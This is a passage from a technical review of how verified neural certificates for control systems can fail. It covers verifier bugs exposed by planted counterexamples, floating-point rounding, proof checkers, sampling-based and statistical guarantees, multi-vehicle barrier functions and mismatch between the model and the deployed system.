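The planted points also had to be hard to find. Many verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, and if the search succeeds, the code that constructs proofs never runs. The training loss therefore had two conflicting parts. One pushed the network to mislabel the planted point, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the point easier to find. The other trained the network to correctly label any mislabelled points that an attack program found in the neighbourhood. Correcting the newest points tended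 to undo earlier corrections, so training reused the attack points from the last 300 rounds, and in tests without this reuse, no planted counterexample stayed hidden.

Zhou and colleagues then ran much more intensive searches and discarded every planted point the searches found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks of nine designs. In two networks they examined closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly labelled point, in neighbourhoods that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

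In tests of α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou, three of these tools reported false proofs, on five networks in total.

| Network | Planted counterexamples | False proofs by α,β-CROWN | False proofs by NeuralSAT | False proofs by Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, first network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, second network | 9 | 6 or 9 | 3 or 9 | 0 |
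| Hyperbolic tangent | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, first network | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, second network | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The table gives two numbers where the result depended on whether the tool split the input region or the neurons. No tool reported a false proof on the other networks, including all the fully connected ones and the ordinary convolutional ones with ReLU neurons.

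The errors on pooling networks came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over a grid of values and outputs the average at each stop. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves between stops. The library computed bounds as if the two were equal, so when they differed, it gave invalid bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect Marabou's connection to a quadratic programming engine in Gurobi, a commercial solver.

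Comparing tools would not have exposed the pooling bug. The two tools that agreed were running the same faulty code, a software version of the common-cause failures that worried Littlewood and Rushby. The other tools did not prove any property of the pooling networks, even in problems with no planted counterexample. Their lack of false proofs on these networks is weak evidence that they can be trusted, since a tool that always ran out of time would also produce none.

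A result with no false proofs on the whole benchmark would support only a modest claim about a tool's error rate. A tool that gave false proofs on 1.5% of such problems would have about a 4% chance of giving none on all 206. Such a result would be good evidence of an error rate below 1.5% if the problems were independent, but the table shows that errors cluster by type of network. If we instead count the 25 networks that contain a hidden counterexample, the same reasoning supports only an error rate below about 11%.

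The benchmark can also miss subtle bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks. False proofs appeared only when the bugs shrank the tools' bounds by at least 26% or made the tools skip at least 38% of the new subproblems at each split.

These networks were classifiers, but the same tools check certificates. Li and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for the cart and the quadrotor, and Mandal and colleagues used Marabou for the docking spacecraft. Pooling layers are designed for images and are of little use in certificates, but many certificates contain hyperbolic tangents. Checking certificates also relies on code for slopes and products that a classifier benchmark may never run. Developers could plant errors in certificates too. In the running example, the Lyapunov condition applies everywhere except at the target. On the region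 |x| ≤ 1.0001, V = x² violates it only in two strips 0.0001 wide at the ends, so any tool that verifies V on the whole region has a bug.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about the deployed network, because that network rounds its results. Szász and colleagues showed this by building tampered networks, and they therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program could produce.

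The difference matters because the order of additions can change a rounded result, as the earlier example with 2⁵³ showed. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it again. In that order the answer is 512. If the program starts with 2⁵³ instead, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and subtracting 2⁵³ at the end leaves 0. A verifier that follows the first order computes an interval around 512 that does not include 0.

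Engineers often do not control the order of arithmetic operations, which depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs the program handles at once. Szász and colleagues ran one of their tampered digit classifiers on a graphics processor using PyTorch, a common machine learning library. It labelled 98.11% of images correctly when it processed them ten at a time, but 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

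If the order of arithmetic operations is fixed and known, a verifier can bound the deployed result by following the same order at the same precision and always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. A small controller that runs the same compiled code on every cycle may meet this condition. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst one, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

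Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters when nobody has tampered with the network. The study's certifier bounds how steeply a classifier's outputs can change and accepts an input if the winning class leads by more than that bound times the permitted distance. The certifier's code is formally verified and computes with exact fractions, so any failure would come from rounding in the network.

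Murray found false certificates for ordinary 32-bit networks, but only for permitted distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances normally used with these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found none.

An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding erases smaller differences before the subtraction. The altered network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, which labels small colour photographs, produced at least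 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

Ordinary rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate a proof that has a comfortable margin, but a proof in exact arithmetic does not show when rounding is out of the ordinary. Murray's method bounds the rounding error and accepts an input only if its margin also exceeds that bound. This reduced the share of certified images from 95.7% to 95.5% for the digit classifier and from 46% to 19% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, or to 33% using measurements from a more precise run. With 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no images.

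The same approach would work for certificates. A certificate used only in a proof never runs on the machine, but the controller does, and its rounding slightly changes the next state. If rounding moves the next state by at most 10⁻⁶ and the slope of V is at most 10, V changes by at most 10⁻⁵. A proof that V falls by at least 10⁻³ per step still holds for the rounded controller, but a proof that it falls by at least 10⁻⁷, the requirement in Mandal and colleagues' docking study, might not. If the barrier function runs on the machine as part of a filter, its own rounding also has to be included.

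Another option is to verify the deployed code itself, which can catch rounding errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. This matters for the monotone certificates in the last section, because checking only the corners of a box assumes that the certificate never decreases.

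Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which analyse C programs including their rounding, on 912 neural network problems. On average the tools gave correct answers to 11% of the problems, wrong answers to 3%, and no definite answer to the rest. Most wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, reported ten unsafe programs as safe. The problems included 296 about small controllers, such as those that balance a pole on a cart or dock a spacecraft. CBMC answered 80 of these correctly, and the other seven tools answered none. Software verifiers can therefore sometimes handle a single layer with its rounding, but they are not yet practical for verifying a whole neural controller.

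### Rounding inside the solver

Solvers also round, and whether the error is dangerous depends on its direction. Verifiers search for violations, so loosening a constraint can add false violations but cannot hide real ones. The δ in dReal and the tolerances in a MILP solver both loosen constraints. In the ReLU encoding described earlier, the constraint y ≤ uz forces a neuron's output to zero when z = 0. If the solver accepts z = 0.00001 as zero and u is 1,000, a neuron that should be off can output 0.01, and the solver may report a violation that does not exist.

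Rounding errors during pruning can instead lead to a false proof. Branch and bound discards a branch when the computed bound indicates that it contains no violation. Suppose V rises by up to 2 × 10⁻⁹ somewhere in a branch, but rounding errors put the computed upper bound on the change in V at −10⁻⁹. The solver then discards the branch even though it contains a violation.

Users can make a similar mistake when a solver stops early. A solver maximising the change in V tracks the largest change it has found and an upper bound on the largest possible change. If these are −0.002 and 0.001, the certificate is still unproved, but a script that reads only the first number would record a success.

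Bound propagation can avoid pruning errors by rounding every bound outwards, which only loosens it. It isn't always clear whether a tool does this. Szász and colleagues list the CROWN family, which includes α,β-CROWN, among the methods that handle their own rounding correctly, but Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among those that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. An assessor would have to check how the tool handles rounding in the version and settings used.

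Some evidence suggests that optimisation solvers are the weaker point. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and co-authors built a network designed to trigger numerical errors inside verifiers. When Szász and colleagues ran it against their own set of tools, it fooled three, all of which used some form of optimisation, and none that relied on bound propagation alone. Engineers can reduce the risk by requiring the certificate conditions to hold by a margin, such as 10⁻⁴, that is much larger than the solver's usual errors. This precaution is sensible, but it guarantees nothing unless someone has also bounded the solver's error.

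### Checking the proof instead of the tool

A mature verifier is too large and changes too often for anyone to prove all its code correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that developers of SMT solvers already use. The verifier records a proof of its answer, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, checks that proof. Even if the verifier has bugs, a false proof will fail the check.

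A counterexample needs no such record, since anyone can evaluate the network at that point. Showing that no counterexample exists is harder. For linear inequalities, the solution is a result known as the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can always multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get a plain contradiction. Take these two:

- 3 − x − 2y ≥ 0
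- 2x + 4y − 8 ≥ 0

Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so no x and y can satisfy both. The multipliers 2 and 1 form a Farkas vector. Finding the vector may take a linear programming solver a long time, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

ReLU neurons are not linear, so Marabou splits the problem into cases that are. It records the splits as a proof tree, with a Farkas vector at the end of each branch. Desmartin and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1, the neurons a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output y = 2b − a. To prove that y never reaches 4, Marabou supposes that y ≥ 4 and considers two cases for b:

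- If b is off, then b ≤ 0. The sum (y − 4) + a + 2(0 − b) cannot be negative, because none of its terms is. Substituting 2b − a for y gives −4, a contradiction.
- If b is on, then b ≤ 1. The sum (y − 4) + a + 2(1 − b) cannot be negative either, but the same substitution gives −2.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and that each ends in a contradiction. It also checks any tighter bounds that Marabou derived, such as b ≤ 1, which come with their own vectors.

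Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic, so it raises some of the same doubts as the verifier. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that can compute with exact numbers. They proved in Imandra that a valid vector rules out any solution, that each ReLU split covers all cases, and that Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds are correct. They have not yet combined these results into a single theorem that everything the checker accepts is true.

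Desmartin and colleagues tried both checkers on proofs for 90 queries about a robot navigation network, and both accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took 106 seconds on average, and the C++ checker about 0.05 seconds. They attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the Imandra checker easier to prove correct, and they expect to speed it up. In a learner–verifier loop, only the final round needs a checked proof, because earlier rounds end in counterexamples, which are easy to confirm.

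### The cost of recording proofs

Producing a proof also slows the verifier down. Wu and colleagues note that Marabou's proof mode supports only some of the verifier's features, and not parallel solving. The mode records the steps of Marabou's own solver, so it records nothing when Marabou uses Gurobi to solve the whole problem. Proofs can also be very large, because the proof tree grows each time the solver splits the problem into cases.

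*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes shrinking the network before verifying it, by merging neurons that have similar bounds. Suppose two neurons always output between 0.9 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 3. Together they contribute between 4.5 and 5, so the smaller network can replace both with that interval. A complete proof then has two parts, one showing that the smaller network allows every output of the original and another showing that the smaller network is safe.

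The method first verifies the smaller network with any fast tool and produces a proof only if that succeeds. If the merging removed too much detail and produced a false counterexample, the method restores some of the detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues expect this to give much smaller proofs, but they presented it as work in progress, without an implementation or measurements.

Most neural network verifiers offer no comparable proof. When Zhou and colleagues introduced SoundnessBench, they wrote that only one base verifier produced proofs, which excluded α,β-CROWN and PyRAT. Gurobi does not produce checkable proofs for mixed-integer problems either. The largest results for general nonlinear systems in the last section came from α,β-CROWN, so a safety case that used those results would have to argue that the verifier's code can be trusted. The standards for qualifying software tools,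 covered in a later section, are one way to make that argument.

### Combining solvers with Lean

Some SMT solvers can record proofs, but the certificate tools described so far generally accept "unsat" without one. *LLM2Cert*, which Cao and colleagues published in October 2026, uses Lean for conditions that the solvers cannot settle. After its language model proposes a certificate, the software turns each condition into a separate statement to prove. It sends each statement either to SMT solvers, with a 30-second limit, or to a second language-model agent that tries to prove it in Lean. If the solvers time out or dReal returns "δ-sat", the statement also goes to Lean. In Peruffo and colleagues' loop, a "δ-sat" result led to retraining instead.

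The disc-avoidance example from the first section shows why this helps. SMT solvers quickly proved three of the four conditions. The fourth condition, that the barrier function rises on its boundary, contained a cosine and covered an unbounded plane. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines, dReal requires bounded variables, and cvc5 timed out. The language model's first two Lean proofs failed because of a wrong lemma name and a mismatched argument. The model used the error messages to write a third proof, which Lean accepted.

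This works even if the language model is unreliable. The model can write the proof but cannot change the statement being proved. A small core program in Lean checks each step, and a separate audit rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms. A mistake by the model therefore wastes time but does not get a false proof accepted.

Of the 81 certificates the system verified, 22 had at least one condition that SMT solvers alone could not settle. The benchmark states every condition exactly, without the small excluded neighbourhood around the target that dReal usually needs. However, *LLM2Cert* does not re-check an "unsat" answer in Lean, so many of its results still depend on the solvers being correct. Its certificates are explicit formulas rather than neural networks, and writing a Lean proof about a network with hundreds of neurons could be much harder.

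### Errors that remain after checking

A proof checker confirms that the constraints it receives have no solution, but not that they describe the right system. Desmartin and colleagues' checker starts from the query that Marabou used. If Marabou parses the network file incorrectly, or an engineer enters a wrong coefficient in the dynamics, the checker will accept a valid proof about the wrong system. It would also miss a pooling error introduced while the tool was translating the network into constraints. Engineers can catch many such errors with little effort by comparing the outputs of the constraints and the deployed program at thousands of random states. A wrong stride or coefficient usually changes the output at almost every state.

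Checking a proof also does not account for rounding in the deployed controller. The Imandra checker uses exact numbers, so it removes rounding errors only from the proof. Covering the controller requires a bound on its rounding error and a margin in the certificate conditions that is larger than the effect of that error.

The assessor still has to trust the proof checker, the theorem prover behind it, the compiler and the computer. These are separate from the verifier, which searches for the proof, so a bug in the verifier would lead the assessor to accept a false result only if the checker also failed to reject the faulty proof. A second checker, written independently in another language, would reduce the remaining risk, provided it built its own constraints from the original network file rather than reusing the first checker's input.

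## How certificates fail between samples and outside the verified region

For systems that current verifiers cannot handle, researchers usually train a certificate on sampled states and test it on more of them. A certificate that passes every test can still violate its conditions between the samples, or in parts of the region with few samples, such as the edge of the safe set. The system can also start in, or drift to, states far from any sample. A sound verifier rules out violations within the region it covers, but even a verified certificate offers no protection when the system starts outside that region or drifts out of it.

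### Violations between sample points

Training can reach zero loss while violations remain between the samples, as the candidate B = 1.21 − x² showed earlier. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) treats the loss on samples as an approximation to the loss over the whole region, so it adds a separate verification step. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) warn in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* that a network with zero loss may violate the barrier condition almost everywhere.

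The running example, dx/dt = −x + x³, shows how widespread such violations can be. The function V = x² falls along every trajectory that starts within 0.9 of the target. Now add a ripple, so that

V = x² + 0.05 sin²(10πx),

and test it at ±0.1, ±0.2 and so on up to ±0.9. The ripple and its slope are both zero at all these points, so every test gives the same result as for x², and the loss is zero. At x = 0.475, however, V rises at a rate of 0.23 as the system moves towards the target.

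Random samples would soon expose this ripple because it causes violations over much of the region. But a large random sample could also miss a single narrow ripple.

### The edge of the safe set

Even a large sample covers a high-dimensional state space sparsely. Dawson and colleagues trained their spacecraft certificate on 100,000 states, but the spacecraft has six state variables, so a grid with that many points would have fewer than seven along each axis.

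Samples taken from trajectories are even scarcer near the edge of the safe set. Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, trained a neural network to steer a simulated car and took their safe samples from the states the car visited. A car that follows its path well is rarely close to leaving the road, so these samples provide the least information about the states where the certificate matters most.

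The edge of the safe set is also the hardest part to get right. The drone in the earlier example flies towards a wall at 4 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. At 1 metre from the wall it has not crashed, but no permitted input can prevent the crash. The safe set therefore ends well before the wall, at a distance that depends on the drone's speed. A certificate that puts this edge slightly too close to the wall will class some states as safe when a crash is already unavoidable.

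### States that nobody sampled

Suppose an engineer samples the running example only where |x| ≤ 0.9. V = x² falls at every sample except the target itself, yet the system diverges if it starts at 1.1. More samples from the same interval cannot reveal this, because a system that settles from every starting state could behave identically within that interval. One such system obeys the same equation up to |x| = 0.9 and dx/dt = −0.19x beyond it.

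A machine can get outside the interval in several ways. It may be 1.1 from its set point when someone switches it on, or a knock may move it from 0.85 to 1.05. If the sampled region is not forward invariant, the system's own motion can carry it out. Changes in the dynamics, which a later section covers, can also move it outside.

Sometimes the simulator limits which states can be sampled. Qin and colleagues could place the car in any state in two of their simulators, but in the third, a racing game called TORCS, they could start it only from a small range of positions.

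A learned certificate returns a number even for states far from its training data, and that number may be meaningless. Suppose the true certificate is V = x² and a monitor raises an alarm when V exceeds 0.81. The monitor would catch the state x = 1.1, where V is 1.21. But a network trained to approximate V only on |x| ≤ 0.9 might return 0.5 there, and a monitor using that value would raise no alarm. A runtime monitor should therefore also check directly that the state lies within the verified region.

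### How samples can become a proof

Checking a condition at sampled states can prove that it also holds between them, given a bound on how quickly the margin by which it holds can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Suppose the margin has Lipschitz constant L and is at least m at every point of a one-dimensional grid. Every state between grid points is within half a grid spacing of one of them, so its margin is at least m − L × spacing/2. The condition therefore holds at all these states if the spacing is less than 2m/L.

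For V = x² in the running example, the condition requires −dV/dt = 2x²(1 − x²) to be positive. Between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, this expression is smallest at x = 0.1, where it equals 0.0198. Its slope is steepest at x = 0.9, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 2.232. The spacing between tests must therefore be less than 2 × 0.0198/2.232, or about 0.0177, so 46 equal intervals are enough. Tests at their 47 endpoints, together with the Lipschitz constant, prove the condition for every state between 0.1 and 0.9. The tested range can't extend to the target because the margin there is zero.

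The same method would expose the ripple, which raises the Lipschitz constant from 2.232 to about 39. At that value, samples 0.1 apart are much too far apart to prove that the certificate holds between them.

Using a single constant for the whole interval requires more subintervals than necessary, because the smallest margin and the steepest slope occur at opposite ends. If the engineer splits the interval at 0.5 and uses separate figures for each half, 11 subintervals are enough on the left and 2 on the right. Dawson and colleagues note that some methods use adaptive grids like this, but that Lipschitz arguments remain conservative because they assume the worst possible change between samples.

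A bigger problem is the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 points on each of six axes has 10¹² points, which would take more than 11 days to test at a million per second. The spacing also has to shrink, because a corner of a six-dimensional cube is about 2.4 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face.

Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, build the Lipschitz test into training. They divide the states into boxes and evaluate the barrier conditions at the centre of each. Let η be the worst result, with a negative value meaning that every condition holds with room to spare, and let ε be the greatest distance from any state to the nearest centre. The certificate is valid everywhere if

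Lε + η ≤ 0.

Training favours less steep networks because a smaller L allows a coarser grid. The method needs a way to observe the next state from each sampled one and a Lipschitz constant for the unknown dynamics, but it doesn't need the system's equations. No finite set of observations can establish that constant, and the proof fails if it is too small, so an assessor would want to know where it came from.

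Knowledge of a system's structure can reduce the number of samples much further. Dawson and colleagues trained a certificate for a car that had to follow many different paths, using only two steering scenarios, maximum effort to the left and to the right. The certificate condition is linear in the steering uncertainty, so if it holds at both extremes in a given state, it holds for everything between them in that state. The two scenarios therefore cover all the paths, but the car's states still have to be checked separately.

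### What a statistical guarantee covers

Random samples can support a weaker claim without a Lipschitz constant. If a fraction ε of the states in a region violate a condition, the chance that N independent random samples all miss them is (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.00003 and N = 100,000, this is about 5%. So after 100,000 samples without a violation, an assessor can be 95% confident that no more than 3 states in 100,000 violate the condition.

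Statisticians call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the 95% confidence, which allows for an unlucky draw of samples. "Approximately" refers to the small fraction of states that may still violate the condition. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes less than five times as many samples, but making the fraction a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

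The method is attractive because this calculation does not depend on the number of state variables, so 100,000 samples give the same guarantee for a pendulum as for a fleet of drones.

The calculation assumes that the certificate was fixed before anyone drew the samples. If engineers also use the samples to choose the certificate, it may fit those samples and little else. The scenario approach allows for this when the choice is a convex optimisation problem. For a problem with d adjustable numbers, (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) samples are enough, where β is the chance of an unlucky draw. With ε = 0.001, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this comes to about 48,000 samples. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the formula does not apply to its weights. The simplest remedy is to freeze the network and test it on fresh samples. Some researchers instead use generalisation bounds, which allow for the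 network's flexibility, but Dawson and colleagues find that these tend to be conservative.

The probability in all these guarantees ranges over states drawn in the same way as the samples. A safety case usually needs a probability over runs of the system, which can be very different. Consider a stable system in which

dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = −10x₂,

with |x₁| ≤ 2 and |x₂| ≤ 1. The second variable shrinks much faster than the first, so trajectories crowd together along the x₁ axis on their way to the target. Now suppose a fault in the controller causes violations in one small patch around the point (0.5, 0), 0.01 wide and 0.004 high. The patch makes up one part in 200,000 of the region, so 100,000 random samples have a 61% chance of missing it. Yet every trajectory that starts with x₁ ≥ 1 runs into it, and those starting states make up a quarter of the region.

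Whether the patch does any harm depends on how the system moves inside it. If the system keeps its normal speed, it crosses in about 0.02 units of time, so V can rise only slightly before it falls again. Dawson and colleagues mention "almost Lyapunov" theory, which proves convergence to a small neighbourhood of the target despite small areas of violation, provided that the system has no resting point away from the target. If the patch contains a resting point that attracts the system, a quarter of all starting states may end up there. Violations are more serious for barrier functions, because a single crossing of the boundary can cause an accident.

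Even when a system visits states in the same proportions as the samples, the risk accumulates over a run. If 3 states in 100,000 violate a condition, a run of 1,000 steps has up to a 3% chance of reaching one of them.

The guarantee weakens further if the system meets different states in service than in testing. Gokavarapu and colleagues prove that the average loss then rises by at most the size of the shift multiplied by the loss's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.001 on the test distribution, its Lipschitz constant is 10, and the states move by 0.05 on average. The bound on the new average is 0.501, which is nearly useless. The result requires a loss that changes gradually, so it does not apply to a simple count of violations.

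A targeted search for violations may find more than random sampling does. But as Gokavarapu and colleagues point out, the search is heuristic, so finding no violations does not by itself prove that there are none in any state.

### Measured violation rates

Exact checks can refute trained certificates, as Ren and colleagues showed. Other experiments measured how much of the region or boundary was at fault.

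Wang and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated pendulum, testing each result at a million points on a grid of angles and angular velocities. NeuralCLBF, which has no verifier, had trained on a million states. Its certificate violated the barrier condition at 13 test points (0.0013%), in sparse areas. Wang and colleagues note that nobody has studied how such areas grow as systems become more complex.

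A learner–verifier loop with an SMT solver reached its limit of 100 rounds without a proof. Its last candidate failed at 0.77% of the points, almost 600 times as many as NeuralCLBF. An assessor can therefore give credit for a final proof, but not for rounds of training on counterexamples that failed to produce one.

Wang and colleagues' own loop used bound propagation to verify a network with 36 hidden neurons, and the test grid contained no violations. The whole process took 20 minutes, compared with 10 for NeuralCLBF, so there is little reason to skip the proof on a system this small. The verified safe set was also larger.

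Qin and colleagues studied cars, for which they did not expect to find a complete certificate. They defined an almost-barrier function, which satisfies the usual conditions except on a small fraction of its boundary. They call these parts of the boundary "leaking" areas because a trajectory could cross from the safe side to the unsafe side there. To find them, they divided the states around the boundary into cells and tried to show that the barrier function rises throughout each cell.

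| Simulated car | Speed | Barrier function's inputs | Safe and unsafe samples | Retraining rounds | Boundary left uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model without tyre slip | 30 m/s | 3 | 20,000 | 50 | 0.95% |
| Model with tyre slip | 10 m/s | 2 | 40,000 | 440 | 13.6% |
| TORCS racing simulator | 20 m/s | 2 | 40,000 | 587 | 8.86% |

For the model with tyre slip, training on samples produced a function that looked like a barrier but, before retraining, violated the barrier condition on more than half of its boundary.

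These percentages are not comparable with the pendulum's, because Wang and colleagues measured violations as a share of the whole state space, while Qin and colleagues measured them as a share of the boundary, where a violation does the most damage. A cell may also be uncertified without containing a violation, if the bounds are too loose to rule one out.

The certified part of the boundary is weaker evidence than it appears. Qin and colleagues estimated the car's dynamics from simulator samples and assumed that second derivatives were negligible, so their bounds are not guaranteed. In the two harder cases, the barrier function uses only the car's distance and angle from its path. The check takes speed and other variables from the most similar recorded state, so it does not cover every speed at which the car might reach the boundary.

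An assessor would also need a separate argument that the unsafe set includes every state that could cause harm. The unsafe samples were states that, according to a vote among their nearest neighbours, did not closely resemble those the car had visited. The same kind of vote decided how to relabel counterexamples before retraining.

### Graph control barrier functions

The largest fleets with learned certificates rely on sampling. In *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023) trained a certificate and a controller for vehicles that sense only what is nearby. They represented the fleet as a graph that links each vehicle to the vehicles and obstacles within its sensing range. A graph neural network combines information from any number of neighbours, weighted by importance, and returns one barrier value for each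 vehicle. Every vehicle uses a copy of the same network, so vehicles can be added without retraining.

The networks were trained with 16 vehicles and tested with up to 1,024 in two dimensions and 4,096 in three. In a talk at MIT, *Learning with Certificate Functions for Automotive Systems*, Fan (2023) said that engineers could deploy a controller trained on 16 cars on any number of cars with the same dynamics.

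The method comes with a theorem that vehicles that start without colliding never collide, provided a valid graph control barrier function exists and every vehicle's input satisfies its condition. But nobody has verified that the trained network is such a function, and Zhang and colleagues call formal verification of the system "difficult, if not impossible". They acknowledge that the conditions can fail during use, because the fleet meets situations unlike those in training or because training explored too few states. When the controller violates the condition, their software adjusts it, but stops after a fixed number of attempts even if the condition is still violated.

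The results depended heavily on how crowded the fleet was. When the workspace stayed the same size, success rates (reaching the goal without a collision) for more than 1,000 vehicles ranged from 50% to 100%. When the workspace grew with the fleet and each vehicle travelled a limited distance, the lowest success rate was 97.1% for a simple car model and above 99% for the other two models. This is expected of statistical evidence, because vehicles meet unfamiliar surroundings when density rises but not when the fleet grows at the same density. In a 32-by-32 workspace, a vehicle has on average 0.05 others within its sensing range of 1 when the fleet has 16 vehicles, and about three when it has 1,024.

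The word "proof" can be misleading here, as an earlier method from the same research group shows. In their survey, Dawson and colleagues describe the method as "provably safe" control of more than 1,000 agents, but the proof relies on a generalisation bound, which they class as a relatively soft guarantee. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on their own problems with more than 1,000 vehicles, its success rate was close to zero, though some of the failures may have been vehicles that never arrived rather than collisions.

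A follow-up, *GCBF+* (2024), identifies a fault in the training of the original graph certificates. The loss required the barrier function to be positive at every state far enough from a collision to be judged safe, including some from which a collision was already unavoidable. No valid control barrier function exists for such a set of states, so the theorem's premise was false.

*GCBF+* instead treats a state as safe only if the vehicle avoids collisions for a set number of subsequent steps, usually 32. Shortening this to 4 lowered the safety rate. Without its online adjustments, the original method did about as well as *GCBF+* on vehicles that could change velocity instantly, but was much less safe on those with momentum and limited acceleration. After training with 8 vehicles and 8 obstacles, *GCBF+* achieved success rates above 98% with 1,024 vehicles and 128 obstacles.

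At a success rate of 98% per vehicle, about 20 of 1,024 vehicles fail in a typical run. The figures come from only 96 runs per setting, 32 for each of three trained controllers. Vehicles in the same run interact, so they do not count as independent tests. Even 96 runs without a collision would show only that fewer than about 3% of runs involve one, at 95% confidence.

The condition on each vehicle also assumes that its neighbours use the same controller, so the results do not extend to a road shared with human drivers. The platoon certificates described earlier also transfer from a few vehicles to hundreds, but their guarantee is proved, because a verifier has checked the local conditions it depends on.

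### When statistical evidence is enough

Dawson and colleagues describe statistical checks as perhaps the most convenient option, since they need little beyond the software used for training. For a fleet of 1,000 vehicles with nonlinear dynamics and laser sensors, these checks may be the only practical source of quantitative evidence.

This evidence is strongest when each sample is a complete run, because complete runs would expose a small patch that many trajectories cross. Suppose a warehouse can tolerate a collision between small robots in one run in 1,000. About 3,000 independent runs without a collision would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the robots meet this limit, whether or not the certificate is valid. The runs must match those in service, and nobody may change the controller afterwards. The test runs are then the evidence for safety, and the learned certificate has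 only helped train the controller.

Statistical evidence is poorly suited to systems where a single failure could kill someone, the required failure rate is too low to test, or an opponent can choose the starting state. An opponent would look for states that violate the certificate's conditions, so the small size of the violating region would offer little protection.

Qin and colleagues defend incomplete certificates on different grounds, arguing that a map of where a barrier holds and where it may leak is more informative than a verdict of "not proved". The map can also support a runtime monitor that alerts a human driver when the car enters a state from which it might reach a leaking area within 50 time steps. They found these states by working backwards from the leaking areas, assuming the sharpest bends.

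This argument requires a check that accounts for every cell along the boundary, because the monitor protects only against leaks that have been identified. Testing scattered points would leave any leaks between them undetected. If a sound verifier certified every unmonitored cell, and the monitor measured the state accurately, the car could leave the safe set only through a monitored area. The safety case would then have to show that the driver can take over within those 50 steps.

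## Whether the certified model matches the deployed system

Even when a sound verifier has proved a certificate at every state of a region, the machine can still leave that region, because the proof applies only to the equations that an engineer supplied. Suppose the force that pulls the running example back to its target is weaker than the engineer believed, so the machine really follows

dx/dt = −(1 − d)x + x³.

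With d = 0, the certificate V = x² proves that every trajectory starting within 0.9 of the target stays within that distance and converges to the target. In the deployed system, the equilibria on either side of the target move inwards from ±1 to ±√(1 − d), and every trajectory starting beyond them diverges.

| d | Resting points | A system that starts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | settles at the target |
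| 0.1 | ±0.949 | settles, more slowly |
| 0.19 | ±0.9 | stays at 0.9 |
| 0.36 | ±0.8 | reaches 1 after 0.42 units of time, then diverges |

The set |x| ≤ 0.9 is still safe with d = 0.1, but with d = 0.36 every trajectory that starts between 0.8 and 0.9 diverges, even though the certificate covers those states.

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it is too broad to claim that a learned certificate makes a neural controller unconditionally stable, and no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary size. A useful certificate therefore needs a stated limit on the error it tolerates.

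### Certificates that tolerate a bounded error

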